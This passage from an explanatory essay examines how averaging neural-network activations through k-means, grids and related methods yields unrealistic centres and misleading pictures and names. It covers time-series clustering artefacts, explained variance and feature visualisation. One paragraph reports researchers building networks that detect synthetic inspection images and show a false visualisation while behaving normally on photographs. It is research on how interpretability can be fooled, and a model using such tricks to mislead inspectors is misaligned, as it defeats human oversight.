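With 32,000 clusters, the limit is about 2%. Halving the typical distance between members and their centres would take at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ clusters. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so extra clusters help more than this, but a large k doesn't guarantee realistic centres.

The number of clusters also determines which features are averaged over. Rumbelow describes a hypothetical set of colour words whose activations contain a strong feature for the colour, a weaker one for the language of the sentence and an even weaker one for grammatical role. A coarse clustering has one region per colour and averages over languages and roles. A finer clustering splits each colour by language, and the finest also splits by role. With ten colours, two languages and three roles, the finest clustering has 60 regions, none of which represents French or a grammatical role on its own.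 Her method sets the number of regions through a distance threshold, and her dictionaries for one layer of Gemma range from 226 to 18,674 regions.

Some measures of quality are insensitive to k. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) clustered activations from an early layer of an image classifier with k set to 128, 256 and 512, and found no difference in interpretability. Its interpretability score measures the similarity of the five images that lie furthest along a centre's direction. Five extreme images can look alike even when the typical members of a cluster do not, so the result supports using these centres as directions but provides little evidence about whether they summarise or depict their clusters. Each data point was also already an average of one image's activations over all positions.

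### Running means that absorb the data

Some algorithms process activations one at a time and decide the number of clusters as they go. They compare each activation with the existing centres, add it to the nearest cluster if it lies within a set distance, and otherwise start a new one. If the centres are running means, each new member x moves its centre m:

m ← m + (x − m)/n

where n is the number of members including x. Rumbelow found that this design often produced huge regions that absorbed most of the activations while their centres converged on the overall mean.

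In a cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, two random activations are about 44.7 apart. If the distance threshold is 42, only about 0.3% of pairs are that close, so nearly every activation starts its own cluster.

Eventually, two activations fall within the threshold of each other and merge. Each is about 31.6 from the middle of the cloud, but their mean is only about 24 from it. A typical new activation is about 39.5 from this mean, which is within the threshold, and more than 99% of later activations will be too. Since all the other centres are still single activations about 44.7 away, nearly every new activation joins the merged cluster, and its centre moves further towards the middle.

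Rumbelow uses a real activation to fix each region's position, partly so that its centre cannot drift like this.

### Which methods average whole activations?

Several alternatives to k-means also average whole activations. Ward clustering starts with every activation in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds the least to the total squared error. For clusters with n₁ and n₂ members and centres m₁ and m₂, the increase is

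n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × ‖m₁ − m₂‖²

Ward clustering reduces the same error as k-means, the squared distance between points and their cluster's centre, so the best centre for each cluster is again the mean. However, Ward clustering never undoes a merger, so a bad early merger affects the average of every later cluster that contains it.

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own mean and covariance. The covariance records how far members vary around the mean in each direction. Activations can belong partly to several clouds, so each mean is a weighted average over all the data. In high dimensions the mean is still far from nearly all of its cloud's members, but the researcher can see this from the covariance. A full covariance in 1,000 dimensions has about half a million distinct numbers per cluster. The regions that Shafran and colleagues fit need far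 fewer, because they use a small number of directions to describe most of the variation in each region.

A vector-quantised codebook adds a small trained network. In the version by Yu and colleagues, an encoder transforms each activation before assigning it to the nearest codebook vector, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from that vector. During training, each codebook vector is updated as a moving average of its members, with 99% of the weight on the old value at each step. Because this average still reflects earlier versions of the encoder, the researchers compute a fresh mean for each cluster after training and use it as the concept vector. This is a mean of encoded activations, so it cannot be compared directly with the original network's activations.

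Some codebook vectors have no members for long periods. The training procedure moves these vectors to encoded activations that the current codebook represents badly.

Other methods combine several vectors to represent one activation. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that k-means and these methods solve versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning:

minimise ‖A − ZDᵀ‖²

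Each row of A is an activation, D contains the dictionary atoms, and each row of Z contains the weights used to rebuild one activation. Every method approximates an activation x by z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_kd_k, but under different constraints. K-means allows one atom per activation, with a weight of exactly 1. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows any number of atoms but no negative values in the weights or the atoms. An SAE keeps only a few weights above zero.

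The equation also shows what each method averages. If we hold the weights and all the other atoms fixed, the atom d_j that minimises the error is

d_j = Σ z_j r_j / Σ z_j²

Both sums run over all activations, and r_j is what remains of an activation after subtracting the other atoms' contributions. In k-means, no other atoms contribute, and z_j is 1 for cluster members and 0 for all other activations, so the formula reduces to the mean of the members. In an SAE, the atom is closer to a weighted average of the remainders r_j. SAE training only approximates this formula, because it adjusts the encoder and the atoms together and also limits the number of active atoms.

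| Method | Weights for one activation | What its vectors are |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, Ward | A single weight of 1 | Means of whole activations |
| Gaussian mixture | Shares that add up to 1 | Weighted means of whole activations |
| Vector-quantised codebook | A single weight of 1, after encoding | Means of encoded activations |
| NMF | Any number, none negative | Non-negative parts of activations |
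| SAE | A few above zero | Learned parts of activations |

NMF and SAE atoms are synthetic in a different sense from cluster centres, because they are vectors combined to rebuild activations rather than averages of activations. Consider a network that produces only the activations (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1). K-means with one cluster returns their mean, (4/3, 4/3). NMF with two atoms can rebuild all three activations exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the network never produces, or from (1, 2) and (2, 1), which it does. Both pairs give zero error, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

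A k-means centre always lies within the data's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every activation. Fel and colleagues point out that a standard SAE can place its atoms anywhere in the space, and their archetypal SAEs restrict atoms to the hull. The hull can include a lot of empty space, such as the middle of a ring, so a vector inside it is not necessarily realistic.

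A k-means centre has to represent a whole activation, while an SAE atom represents only part of one and so doesn't have to resemble the whole. This difference doesn't make the centre a worse direction. Klindt and colleagues found that k-means centres scored higher on interpretability than SAE atoms and NMF vectors, although they tested only an early layer of one network.

Some methods group activations without using averages. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely connected groups. This method recovered the languages of the prompts more reliably than standard clustering methods. Because members of such a group only need to be close to their neighbours, the group can follow a curve, and its mean may then be a poor summary.

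Even when k-means runs agree, another clustering method may find different groups. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) tested whether language models group related emotions together. In all seven models, related emotions shared clusters more often than unrelated ones for every combination of five values of k and three random starting points. With average-linkage clustering, which merges groups according to the average distance between their members, the effect was statistically significant in only 10–80% of the settings, depending on the model. That test also used cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance and a smaller sample, so it is unclear which change weakened the effect.

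## Can clustering return tidy centres that the data do not contain?

The best-documented case comes from time series, such as daily share prices. To find recurring patterns in one long series, researchers used to slide a window along it one step at a time, run k-means on the contents of the windows, and present the cluster centres as the typical patterns. In 2003 Eamonn Keogh, Jessica Lin and a colleague reported that the centres were smooth waves with little relation to the series they came from. In a fuller account in 2005, Keogh and Lin concluded that this kind of clustering is meaningless.

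### Sine waves from sliding windows

Sliding a window of four values along a series of ten gives seven windows: values 1 to 4, values 2 to 5, and so on. Each window becomes a point with four coordinates, and k-means treats these points as separate data even though neighbouring windows share three of their four values.

García Gumbao (2019), in *Don’t make this mistake when clustering time series data!*, summarises how Keogh and Lin tested the method. They clustered the same series several times from different starting centres and measured how far apart the resulting sets of centres were. They also measured how far these centres were from those of a different, random dataset. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a score:

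score = distance between runs on the same data / distance between runs on different data

A score near 0 means that repeated runs on a series find similar centres, and that these differ from the centres found in random data. As the score approaches 1, the centres from the series become no closer to one another than to those from random data. Clustering sliding windows gave scores close to 1 for many datasets and algorithms. The problem disappeared when Keogh and Lin clustered separate, whole series, so it came from cutting the series into sliding windows.

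Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, repeated one of the original experiments. They took 30 artificial series of 128 values each, with shapes called cylinder, bell and funnel, and joined them end to end into one series of 3,840 values. They then ran k-means with three clusters on all 3,713 windows of length 128. All three centres were nearly perfect sine waves, although none of the 30 original series is that regular.

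The joined series roughly repeats every 128 steps. When it is written as a sum of sine waves, the wave with a period of 128 is much stronger than the rest. Every window contains one full cycle of that wave, but windows start at different points in the cycle. K-means groups windows with similar starting points. Within each group the strong wave is nearly aligned, so averaging preserves it and mostly cancels the details that vary from one example to the next.

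Idé (2006), in *Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering*, derived this result mathematically. He first rewrote the k-means cost as

cost = Σ ‖x‖² − Σ nⱼ‖mⱼ‖²

where the first sum runs over all windows x, and the second over all clusters, with nⱼ members and centre mⱼ. The first sum doesn't depend on the clustering, so k-means has to make the second as large as possible. Idé then dropped the requirement that a window belongs wholly to one cluster. The best centres now point along the directions in which the windows are strongest overall, which are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix HHᵀ, where H has the windows as its columns. Since the windows include every shift of the series, moving everything by one step barely changes this matrix. When one frequency dominates the series, the leading eigenvectors of such a matrix are close to sine waves of that frequency.

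The eigenvectors match the k-means centres only approximately. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so in this dataset the first two are waves a quarter of a cycle apart and the third has half the period. The three k-means centres all have the full period and are a third of a cycle apart. Idé explains the difference by showing that, when one frequency dominates, the task reduces to clustering sine waves whose starting points are spread evenly over the cycle. The best k centres are then 1/k of a cycle apart.

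These sine waves form a circle in the 128-dimensional space of windows, so the formula for the mean of an arc applies. With three clusters, each centre is the mean of a third of the circle, an arc with a half-angle a of 60° (π/3 radians). The centre's height is therefore sin(a)/a, or about 0.83, times the height of the waves in the data.

A circle also explains why repeated runs disagree. Rotating all three centres by the same angle gives an equally good clustering, so each run can stop at a different rotation. Alexeev and colleagues consider this symmetry the main reason the clustering was meaningless in this experiment. Their simpler example is thousands of points drawn from a round, bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions, where any rotation of the best centres clusters the points about equally well.

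Some researchers had attributed the sine waves to simple smoothing, in which averaging many random shapes removes their detail. Idé considers this inaccurate because a random walk, a series that moves up or down by a random step each time, can also produce sine waves under some conditions. Some series also produce beats, waves whose height rises and falls, which smoothing alone would not create.

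### Flat centres and predictable clusters

Clustering can also return flat lines instead of sine waves. Alexeev and colleagues took the logarithm of Apple's closing share price on 10,590 trading days and clustered all windows of 100 days into ten groups. Every centre was almost flat. Over 42 years the price changed far more than it did within a typical window, so k-means grouped the windows by price level, and the fluctuations within them averaged out. A reader who took the centres for typical patterns would wrongly conclude that Apple's share price hardly moves within 100 days.

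They also prove that centres must be nearly flat when the window is short enough, but the proof covers only spectral clustering, a close relative of k-means, with two clusters. For a random walk, it requires a window much shorter than the cube root of the series length. The cube root of 10,590 is about 22, so a window of 100 would be well outside the proven range if the share price behaved like a random walk. The theorem therefore makes the observed flat centres plausible but does not guarantee them.

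When the window covers a large part of the series, the clusters can be predicted without looking at the data. In a random walk with steps of variance 1, the expected squared distance between two windows of length w that start at times s and t is w|s − t|, because the walk has more time to drift between windows that start further apart. Alexeev and colleagues show that the best clusters for these expected distances are consecutive stretches of equal length. For a walk of 100 values and a window of 50, there are 51 windows, and the three predicted clusters are the first 17, the next 17 and the last 17. In simulations with 1,000 random walks of length 100, k-means often returned consecutive stretches when the window was a sizable fraction of the series.

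The original finding has therefore sometimes been overstated. Rakthanmanon, Keogh and colleagues (2011) write in *Time Series Epenthesis* that the method can produce only sine waves and that its output is essentially independent of its input. But Apple's flat centres are not sine waves, and their heights depend on the prices.

Rakthanmanon and colleagues blame the requirement that every window belong to a cluster. Recordings of sign language, for example, contain meaningless movements that only carry the hands from one sign to the next. The researchers illustrate the effect with a line of text in which three versions of the name David and three of Peter make up 40% of the letters. After they cut the text into overlapping strings of five letters, clustering found the versions of David, but also equally tight clusters of fragments such as "nofpe", "nedpe" and "andpe".

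Other researchers think clustering sliding windows can be made to work. Chen (2007), in *Useful Clustering Outcomes from Meaningful Time Series Clustering*, restricted the clustering to the region of space that the series visits. On 12 varied datasets, this produced distinguishable centres for different series, and the centres kept the character of the series they came from. *Cluster-based stability evaluation in time series data sets* still calls the approach controversial. Rakthanmanon and colleagues report that the most-cited of at least a dozen proposed fixes failed on a relatively simple problem, even after its inventors tuned it.

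The sine-wave result depends on overlapping windows, so it does not automatically carry over to activations. The fifth value in one window is the fourth value in the next. Activations of consecutive tokens have no such link between positions, so Idé's derivation doesn't apply to them. The symmetry problem is more general. If activations were spread evenly around a ring, k-means could place its centres at any rotation, and a researcher who ran it once and named the centres would be naming arbitrary stretches of the ring.

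### Blurred digits and objects

Blurred averages also appear when data points do not overlap. They are easiest to see in images, because the centre of a cluster of images is an image too. Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán (2014), in *The Laplacian K-Modes Algorithm for Clustering*, ran k-means with ten clusters on the raw pixels of 2,000 handwritten digits, 200 of each. They did the same with 20 clusters on 1,440 photographs of 20 objects seen from different angles. In both datasets, some centres were blurry mixtures of different digits or objects.

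One cause is that k-means put different things in the same cluster. In the pictured clusterings, its accuracy against the true labels was 55% for the digits and 65% for the objects. But even a cluster with only one kind of digit can have a misleading centre. Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán show this with seven rotated images of the digit 1, whose mean combines all the orientations and doesn't look like a 1 at any angle.

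The researchers also tested K-modes, a related algorithm that places each centre where the members of its cluster are densest. It reached 56% on the digits, so its groups matched the true digits hardly any better than those of k-means, but its centres had cleaner shapes. Much of the blur must therefore have come from taking the mean, and not only from the mixed groups. The researchers judged the shapes by eye and did not measure the blur.

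More clusters would help somewhat with both causes, since they could separate the digits and divide the rotations into narrower ranges. The mean of a narrow range lies closer to real images, just as the mean of a short arc lies closer to the circle.

### What does explained variance show?

For activations, nobody can judge a centre just by looking at its numbers, so researchers often report the share of variance it explains. This share is

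1 − (mean squared distance to the assigned centre) / (mean squared distance to the overall mean)

It is 0 if the centres do no better than the overall mean, and 1 if every activation lies exactly on its centre.

An informal experiment, which its author described as a weekend project, ran k-means on activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 numbers per activation. With about 4,000 and 16,000 centres, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance. Basic SAEs of the same sizes did about as well, and better ones often exceeded 90%, though SAEs use many vectors to reconstruct each activation and k-means uses only one.

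These are corrected figures. At first, k-means appeared to match SAEs that use more than 100 vectors at a time, but readers noticed that the experiment and the SAE benchmark defined explained variance differently. One of them wrote his own code and got only about 60% for Pythia. On GPT-2, he got about 87% with 3,072 centres, compared with 95% for an SAE with 32 active vectors. These checks support the claim that k-means explains most of the variance, but the exact figure for Pythia remains uncertain.

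The experiment's author also ran k-means on random data and tentatively found that it explained 70–85% of the variance, almost the same as for real activations. He had not checked that code and told readers not to trust the result. If the result held, a high share of explained variance would not be evidence that activations form groups, because k-means could reach it on data without groups.

Whether it could hold depends on the kind of random data. For a bell-shaped cloud with equal variance in all 512 dimensions, the limit given earlier for k clusters, 1 − k^(−2/512), is about 4% with 16,384 centres. The score can be higher on the activations used to fit k-means, because small clusters fit the noise. With 100,000 activations, each cluster would have about six. Even if those six were picked at random, measuring from their own mean instead of the overall mean would reduce the squared distance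 by a sixth. K-means would do better than random picking but still fall far short of 70%.

A random cloud that varies in only a few directions is another matter:

| Dimensions with equal variance | Most that 16,384 centres can explain |
|---|---|
| 512 | 4% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 16 | 70% |
| 10 | 86% |

Li and Subramani found that very few directions hold most of the variance in Pythia's middle layers, so real activations can be closer to the bottom of this table than their 512 dimensions suggest. A random cloud with its variance concentrated in the same way could score highly without containing any groups. A score of 72–87% therefore cannot show on its own that the activations have structure beyond their covariance. The informative comparison is with random data that have the same mean and covariance as the activations. If k-means explains much more of the variance in the real activations than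 in the random data, the activations have some structure that their covariance does not capture.

A high explained-variance score also does not guarantee realistic centres. If k-means explains 80% of the variance, the typical distance from a member to its centre is still about 45% of its typical distance from the overall mean, since √0.2 is about 0.45.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

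Convincing scores can be misleading for SAEs too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing from text. They had a language model write a description of each SAE feature, then tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. These scores and the usual measures of SAE quality were similar for random and trained networks.

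The structure of the text helps explain this result. Even a random network gives the same word similar activations in different places, so an SAE can devote a vector to that word, and "active on the word *river*" is then a correct description. The activations contain this feature, but the random network didn't learn it. The result doesn't show that trained networks contain only such features, since two networks can have the same average score for quite different features.

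An SAE feature from a random network is therefore a different kind of error from an averaging artefact. The mean of seven rotated digits matches none of the images, but the SAE's word feature may match the activations very well. Neither error shows up in the method's own score, whether that is squared error or the quality of descriptions.

### Testing a difference that the clustering created

A researcher may try to show that two clusters are distinct by testing whether their means differ. The usual statistical tests assume that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the data, but k-means uses the data to form groups that are far apart.

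If 100 numbers are drawn from a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, k-means with two clusters splits them roughly in the middle. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, and each half has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The standard error of the difference is 0.6 × √(2/50), or 0.12, so the difference of 1.6 is about 13 standard errors. An ordinary t-test would put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance below one in a trillion, even though all the numbers came from the same bell curve.

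Setting some of the data aside does not solve this. Suppose the researcher finds the two centres with one half of the data, assigns each number in the other half to the nearer centre, and tests only that second half. The numbers above 0 join one group and those below 0 join the other, so the assignment itself again makes the group means differ by about 1.6.

Chen and Witten (2023), in *Selective Inference for k-means Clustering*, offer a test that takes the choice of groups into account. It compares the observed difference only with differences that would have led k-means to the same clusters. In outline, it works as follows:

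1. Run k-means, pick two clusters and measure the distance between their means.
2. Imagine moving the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their means, while leaving everything else about the data unchanged.
3. Work out for which distances k-means would still have made the same assignments at every step.
4. Among those distances only, calculate how likely one at least as large as the observed distance would be if the two true means were equal.

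In the example with 100 numbers, the points on either side of the split are typically only a few hundredths apart, so moving the halves together by more than that would make some points change cluster. This rules out differences much smaller than 1.6, and 1.6 is not unusual among the differences that remain. The test would therefore correctly find no good evidence for two groups.

The method assumes that the data points are independent, that each is normally distributed around its own mean, and that the researcher knows or can estimate the variance. Activations often violate these assumptions because tokens from the same passage share a context and a few dimensions can have extreme values. Clustering one activation per passage would reduce the dependence between points but not the extreme values.

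Some comparisons don't need this correction. If a researcher clusters activations without using the language of each text, and then tests whether one cluster contains more French than another, k-means did not form the clusters to differ in language, so an ordinary test is valid as long as the texts are independent.

Even a valid test of the difference between two means doesn't show whether either mean resembles its members. In the earlier example, the two groups' centres are 20 apart in 1,000 dimensions. With enough data, the corrected test should detect this difference, although nearly every member is far from its own centre.

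## How do averaged centres become misleading pictures and names?

A cluster centre is a list of numbers. To say what the cluster is about, researchers turn the centre into a picture, or name it using a word list or the examples nearest to it. Each method can give a clear result even when the centre resembles none of the cluster's members.

### The Activation Atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made the best-known pictures of averaged activations. They wanted an overview of what each layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 represents, because a picture of a single activation shows only how the network processes one part of one image. Their method has four steps:

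1. Run a million training photographs through the network and record the activation at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Place the activations on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep close neighbours together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the activations in each cell.
4. Run feature visualisation on each average and show the resulting picture in its cell.

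The result is a map of the layer. The map of one middle layer shows animal heads at the top left, with fur, legs, bare ground and water below them.

The grid cells take the place of clusters, but they group activations that are close on the plane, not necessarily in the original space. A flat layout can't preserve all the distances, because at most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another, while nearly all pairs of members in the earlier 1,000-dimension example are about equally far apart. UMAP therefore has to put some pairs much closer together than others, and a cell may average activations that were not especially close in the original space.

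The map also seems to show gradual changes. Carter and colleagues trace paths from one person to a crowd, and from water to a beach to rocky cliffs. They caution that these paths are smooth on the plane, but that they don't know how the paths run in the original space.

They note in their limitations section that the grid size is somewhat arbitrary, and that a poor choice "can sometimes hide important features in the averages". For example, a feature that is on in 1% of a cell's members has only a hundredth of its strength in the average. In some of the maps, the cells get smaller as the reader zooms in, which helps.

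Carter and colleagues also tried k-means, spherical k-means and DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of points. They write that centres from such algorithms are by definition close to clusters of real activations, which a grid on a flat layout cannot guarantee. However, a k-means centre can be far from every member of its cluster. They kept the grid partly because it allows zooming, and partly because pictures of the cluster centres looked worse and were harder to interpret. The comparison was subjective, but the grid gave better pictures despite its weaker link to real activations, which suggests that a clear picture is poor evidence of a realistic average.

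### What the optimiser draws

Feature visualisation adjusts an image to raise a score. If h is the activation that the image produces and v is the average for the cell, the atlas uses

score = (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = ‖h‖ ‖v‖ cosⁿ⁺¹ θ

where θ is the angle between h and v, and a larger n gives the angle more weight. The score rewards a long activation that points roughly along v, whether or not it equals v.

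The length of v multiplies every image's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which image scores highest. A cell with widely scattered members has a short average, but it gets the same picture as a tight cell whose average points in the same direction. The picture therefore leaves out the length, which is the only sign of scatter in the average.

The optimiser can also raise the score by making the activation longer, even if it points less closely along v. With n = 2, an activation of length 1 that points exactly along v scores ‖v‖. An activation of length 3 at an angle of about 46° to v has a cosine of 0.7, so it scores 3 × 0.7³ × ‖v‖, or about 1.03‖v‖.

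Averaging can make a picture look cleaner than any real example. In the earlier example with sparse features, a picture of the centre would show little besides feature A, although every member has nine other features on. If different members have features that never occur together, the picture may instead combine them.

Each cell of the atlas is also labelled with the class that its activations most support. Carter and colleagues estimate the contribution of an activation h to a class as h·g, where the gradient g measures how fast the class's score rises as each number in h increases. The gradient depends on the rest of the image. They calculate the contribution separately for each activation in the cell and average the results, so the label is based on the individual activations, whereas the picture shows the average activation.

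A cell's label and its average activation can disagree. Suppose a cell has the members (2, 0) and (0, 2), with gradients (3, −3) and (−3, 3) for some class. Each member contributes 6, so the cell is labelled as strongly supporting the class. The average of the members is (1, 1), which contributes 0 with either gradient.

In the last layer before classification, the class scores are a linear function of the activations, so the gradients are the same for every image and averaging the contributions gives the same result as calculating the contribution of the average activation. In other layers the two results may differ, although some of the article's captions describe the labels as effects of the average activation. According to the article, the contributions in early layers are so small that the top classes are fairly arbitrary.

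The best evidence that the atlas is useful comes from tests on photographs. One atlas picture associated with great white sharks looked partly like the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 training images each, and the patches changed the network's answer to the intended class about 40% of the time. They chose the examples by hand and tested only one network. They got the ideas for the patches from the atlas, but the evidence of an effect on the network comes from the altered photographs, so it doesn't depend on whether the averages were realistic.

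### How reliable are feature visualisations?

Feature visualisation can mislead even without averaging. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied pictures of single units, which are the individual numbers that a layer computes. They modified InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. The added circuit used a small classifier to tell photographs from synthetic images, then passed on the feather response for photographs and the doughnut response for synthetic images. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

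They also made all 512 units in a layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy. This worked because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The added component was inactive at the levels that photographs reach and dominated the unit's response above them.

These networks were built to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, then fed the pictures back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored around 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, so a synthetic cat was no more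 similar there to photographs of cats than to photographs of pizza. The scores were higher only in the last third.

A picture of a cluster centre could have the same problem. The optimiser may find an image that produces the right direction at the chosen layer, but only through activations in earlier layers that no photograph causes.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what readers can learn from these pictures. A perfect visualisation shows the image a unit responds to most, and perhaps the one it responds to least. Two units can share both images and still respond differently to everything else. So for a general neural network, no method of using the pictures to predict a unit's response to a new image is guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint between its lowest and highest responses. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that typical pictures are uninformative.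 Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to come up with ideas rather than to confirm them, and always alongside real images.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) gives a more favourable example. It visualises directions that researchers found from labelled images of a concept, such as a car, a cat or a pool table. Optimising only for the angle often produced fine-grained noise. When the image was also randomly transformed after each step, the pictures showed exaggerated features of the right concept and agreed with the real images that best matched the direction. The labels let researchers check each picture against a known concept, which they usually can't do with a cluster centre.

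Other recent work tries to make the pictures more natural. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, rather than maximising a response. If the references were the members of a cluster, the picture would depend on how their activations vary as well as on their mean. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that the hand-made constraints in earlier methods can add their own biases, and proposes an alternative.

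More natural pictures would fix problems with the visualisation, but not with the average itself. If the network never produces activations similar to the centre, a realistic picture of it may mislead readers more than a strange one, because they would have no reason to doubt it.

### Names from word lists

For language models, the logit lens can turn a centre into a list of words. Its scores are nearly a linear function of the activation, so the centre's scores are roughly the averages of its members' scores. The word with the highest average need not come first for any member:

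| | "Monday" | "Tuesday" | "day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the members | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| The other half | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The centre's top word is "day", although every member ranks a specific weekday first. "Day" is a sensible summary of the group, but it is wrong as a depiction of any member's top word.

Most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before this last step. If the members have equal lengths, this rescaling doesn't change the order of the words for the centre, but it raises the scores of a short centre. The word list for a scattered cluster can therefore have scores as high as those for a tight cluster.

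### Names from the nearest examples

Researchers can also name a cluster after some of its members, usually those nearest to the centre. An informal 2026 study did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its author collected nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 while the model processed 50,000 documents, leaving out the first token of each. After subtracting the mean and scaling the activations to unit length, the author ran k-means with 64 clusters on a random sample of one million, then repeatedly split clusters in two until there were 2,048.

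Many of the clusters were easy to name. One of the original 64 contained mostly nouns, and two rounds of splitting divided it into objects, spaces, groups and abstract concepts. Other splits made less sense. For example, when the verb cluster split, forms such as "is" and "was" ended up in both new clusters.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was used to test how coherent the clusters were. It was given two sets of 20 short texts, each text with one token marked. One set contained the 20 examples nearest to a single centre, and the other contained one example from each of 20 other clusters. The model had to pick the set that came from a single cluster, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% when the sets came from SAE features.

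The two scores are hard to compare, because the judge saw a very different share of the available examples in each case:

| Source of the examples | Examples available for each | Share that the judge saw |
|---|---|---|
| 64 clusters | about 161,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2,048 clusters | about 5,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 65,536 SAE features | about 39 | about half |

The author suggests this as a possible reason for the SAE's lower score. An SAE feature's weak activations are often hard to interpret, and a selection of half the available examples includes many of them. The clusters' 20 examples came only from the members closest to the centre.

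For the same reason, the 97% supports a name for a cluster's core but not for the whole cluster. Suppose 2% of a cluster's 161,000 members, or about 3,200, are drug names near the centre, and the rest are unrelated technical terms. The 20 members nearest the centre could all be drug names. The judge would then always pick the right set, but the name "drug names" would be wrong for 98% of the cluster.

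Even the nearest members may be far from the centre. In the 1,000-dimension example, where the typical distance is 31.6, the 20 nearest of 161,000 members would still be about 29 away. A name that fits those 20 texts is therefore weak evidence that the centre resembles a real activation.

The test was also fairly easy, because the judge only had to notice which set was more uniform and didn't have to name anything. If every marked token in one set is "in", a reader can spot that without understanding anything else about the cluster. The score was already close to its maximum with 64 clusters and rose only slightly with 2,048. Every trial for a given cluster showed the same 20 examples, so the 500 trials with 64 clusters used each set about eight times, and the result depends on far fewer than 500 separate sets.

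A network with random weights might pass too, since SAEs trained on such networks also scored well. The study lists this as a check still to be done. It also patched centres into the model, which tests how they affect the model's output rather than whether their names are accurate.

A name that fits only a cluster's core is a bigger problem when researchers apply it to new data. Yu and colleagues explain a token in a new text by finding its cluster and showing the cluster's training tokens. A token at the edge of the cluster gets the same explanation as one at the core.

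### Names from groups of images

For image networks, a researcher can show the images in a group instead of a synthetic picture. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, group images by their activations with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN, and display the images in each group. One group from a late layer of a ResNet contained images of people holding fish. In some groups from the prediction layer, fish also appeared only in people's hands. Naming these groups "fish" would have hidden the possibility that the network relies on the people. A reader can notice the people in the photographs but might miss them in an averaged picture.

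Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine-learning practitioners to title several groups, and the practitioners mostly agreed. The researchers warn that people may agree on a concept that the network doesn't use. In their interface, the images that belong most firmly to a group also come first, so a reader who looks at only the top few again sees mainly the core.

### A name that fails on other texts

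A pattern in the top examples may also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the sentences that most strongly activated single units in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have given the unit a convincing name that did not fit the others.

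This was common. Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for units, so a pattern in the top sentences is not evidence that a direction has a special role in the network. Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets.

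Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each dataset fills a different part of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region for each dataset. Sentences close together in the space also tend to have similar meanings, so the top few are likely to have something in common. Finally, the annotators reported patterns at different rates, from about one for every two sets of sentences to more than one per set.

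Some directions did have a stable meaning. For about 23–30% of the unit–word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common along the unit's direction in a given dataset. This held in all four datasets for 1.9% of the pairs, far more than chance would produce.

The study tested directions rather than cluster centres. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish concepts that become more common along a direction from local concepts, which appear only as a group of nearby sentences. A name taken from nearby examples can be correct for a local concept's group but would be wrong for the direction of the group's centre. Texts from another dataset may fall into the same cluster for other reasons, so even a name for the group needs testing on new data.

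### Descriptions in whole sentences

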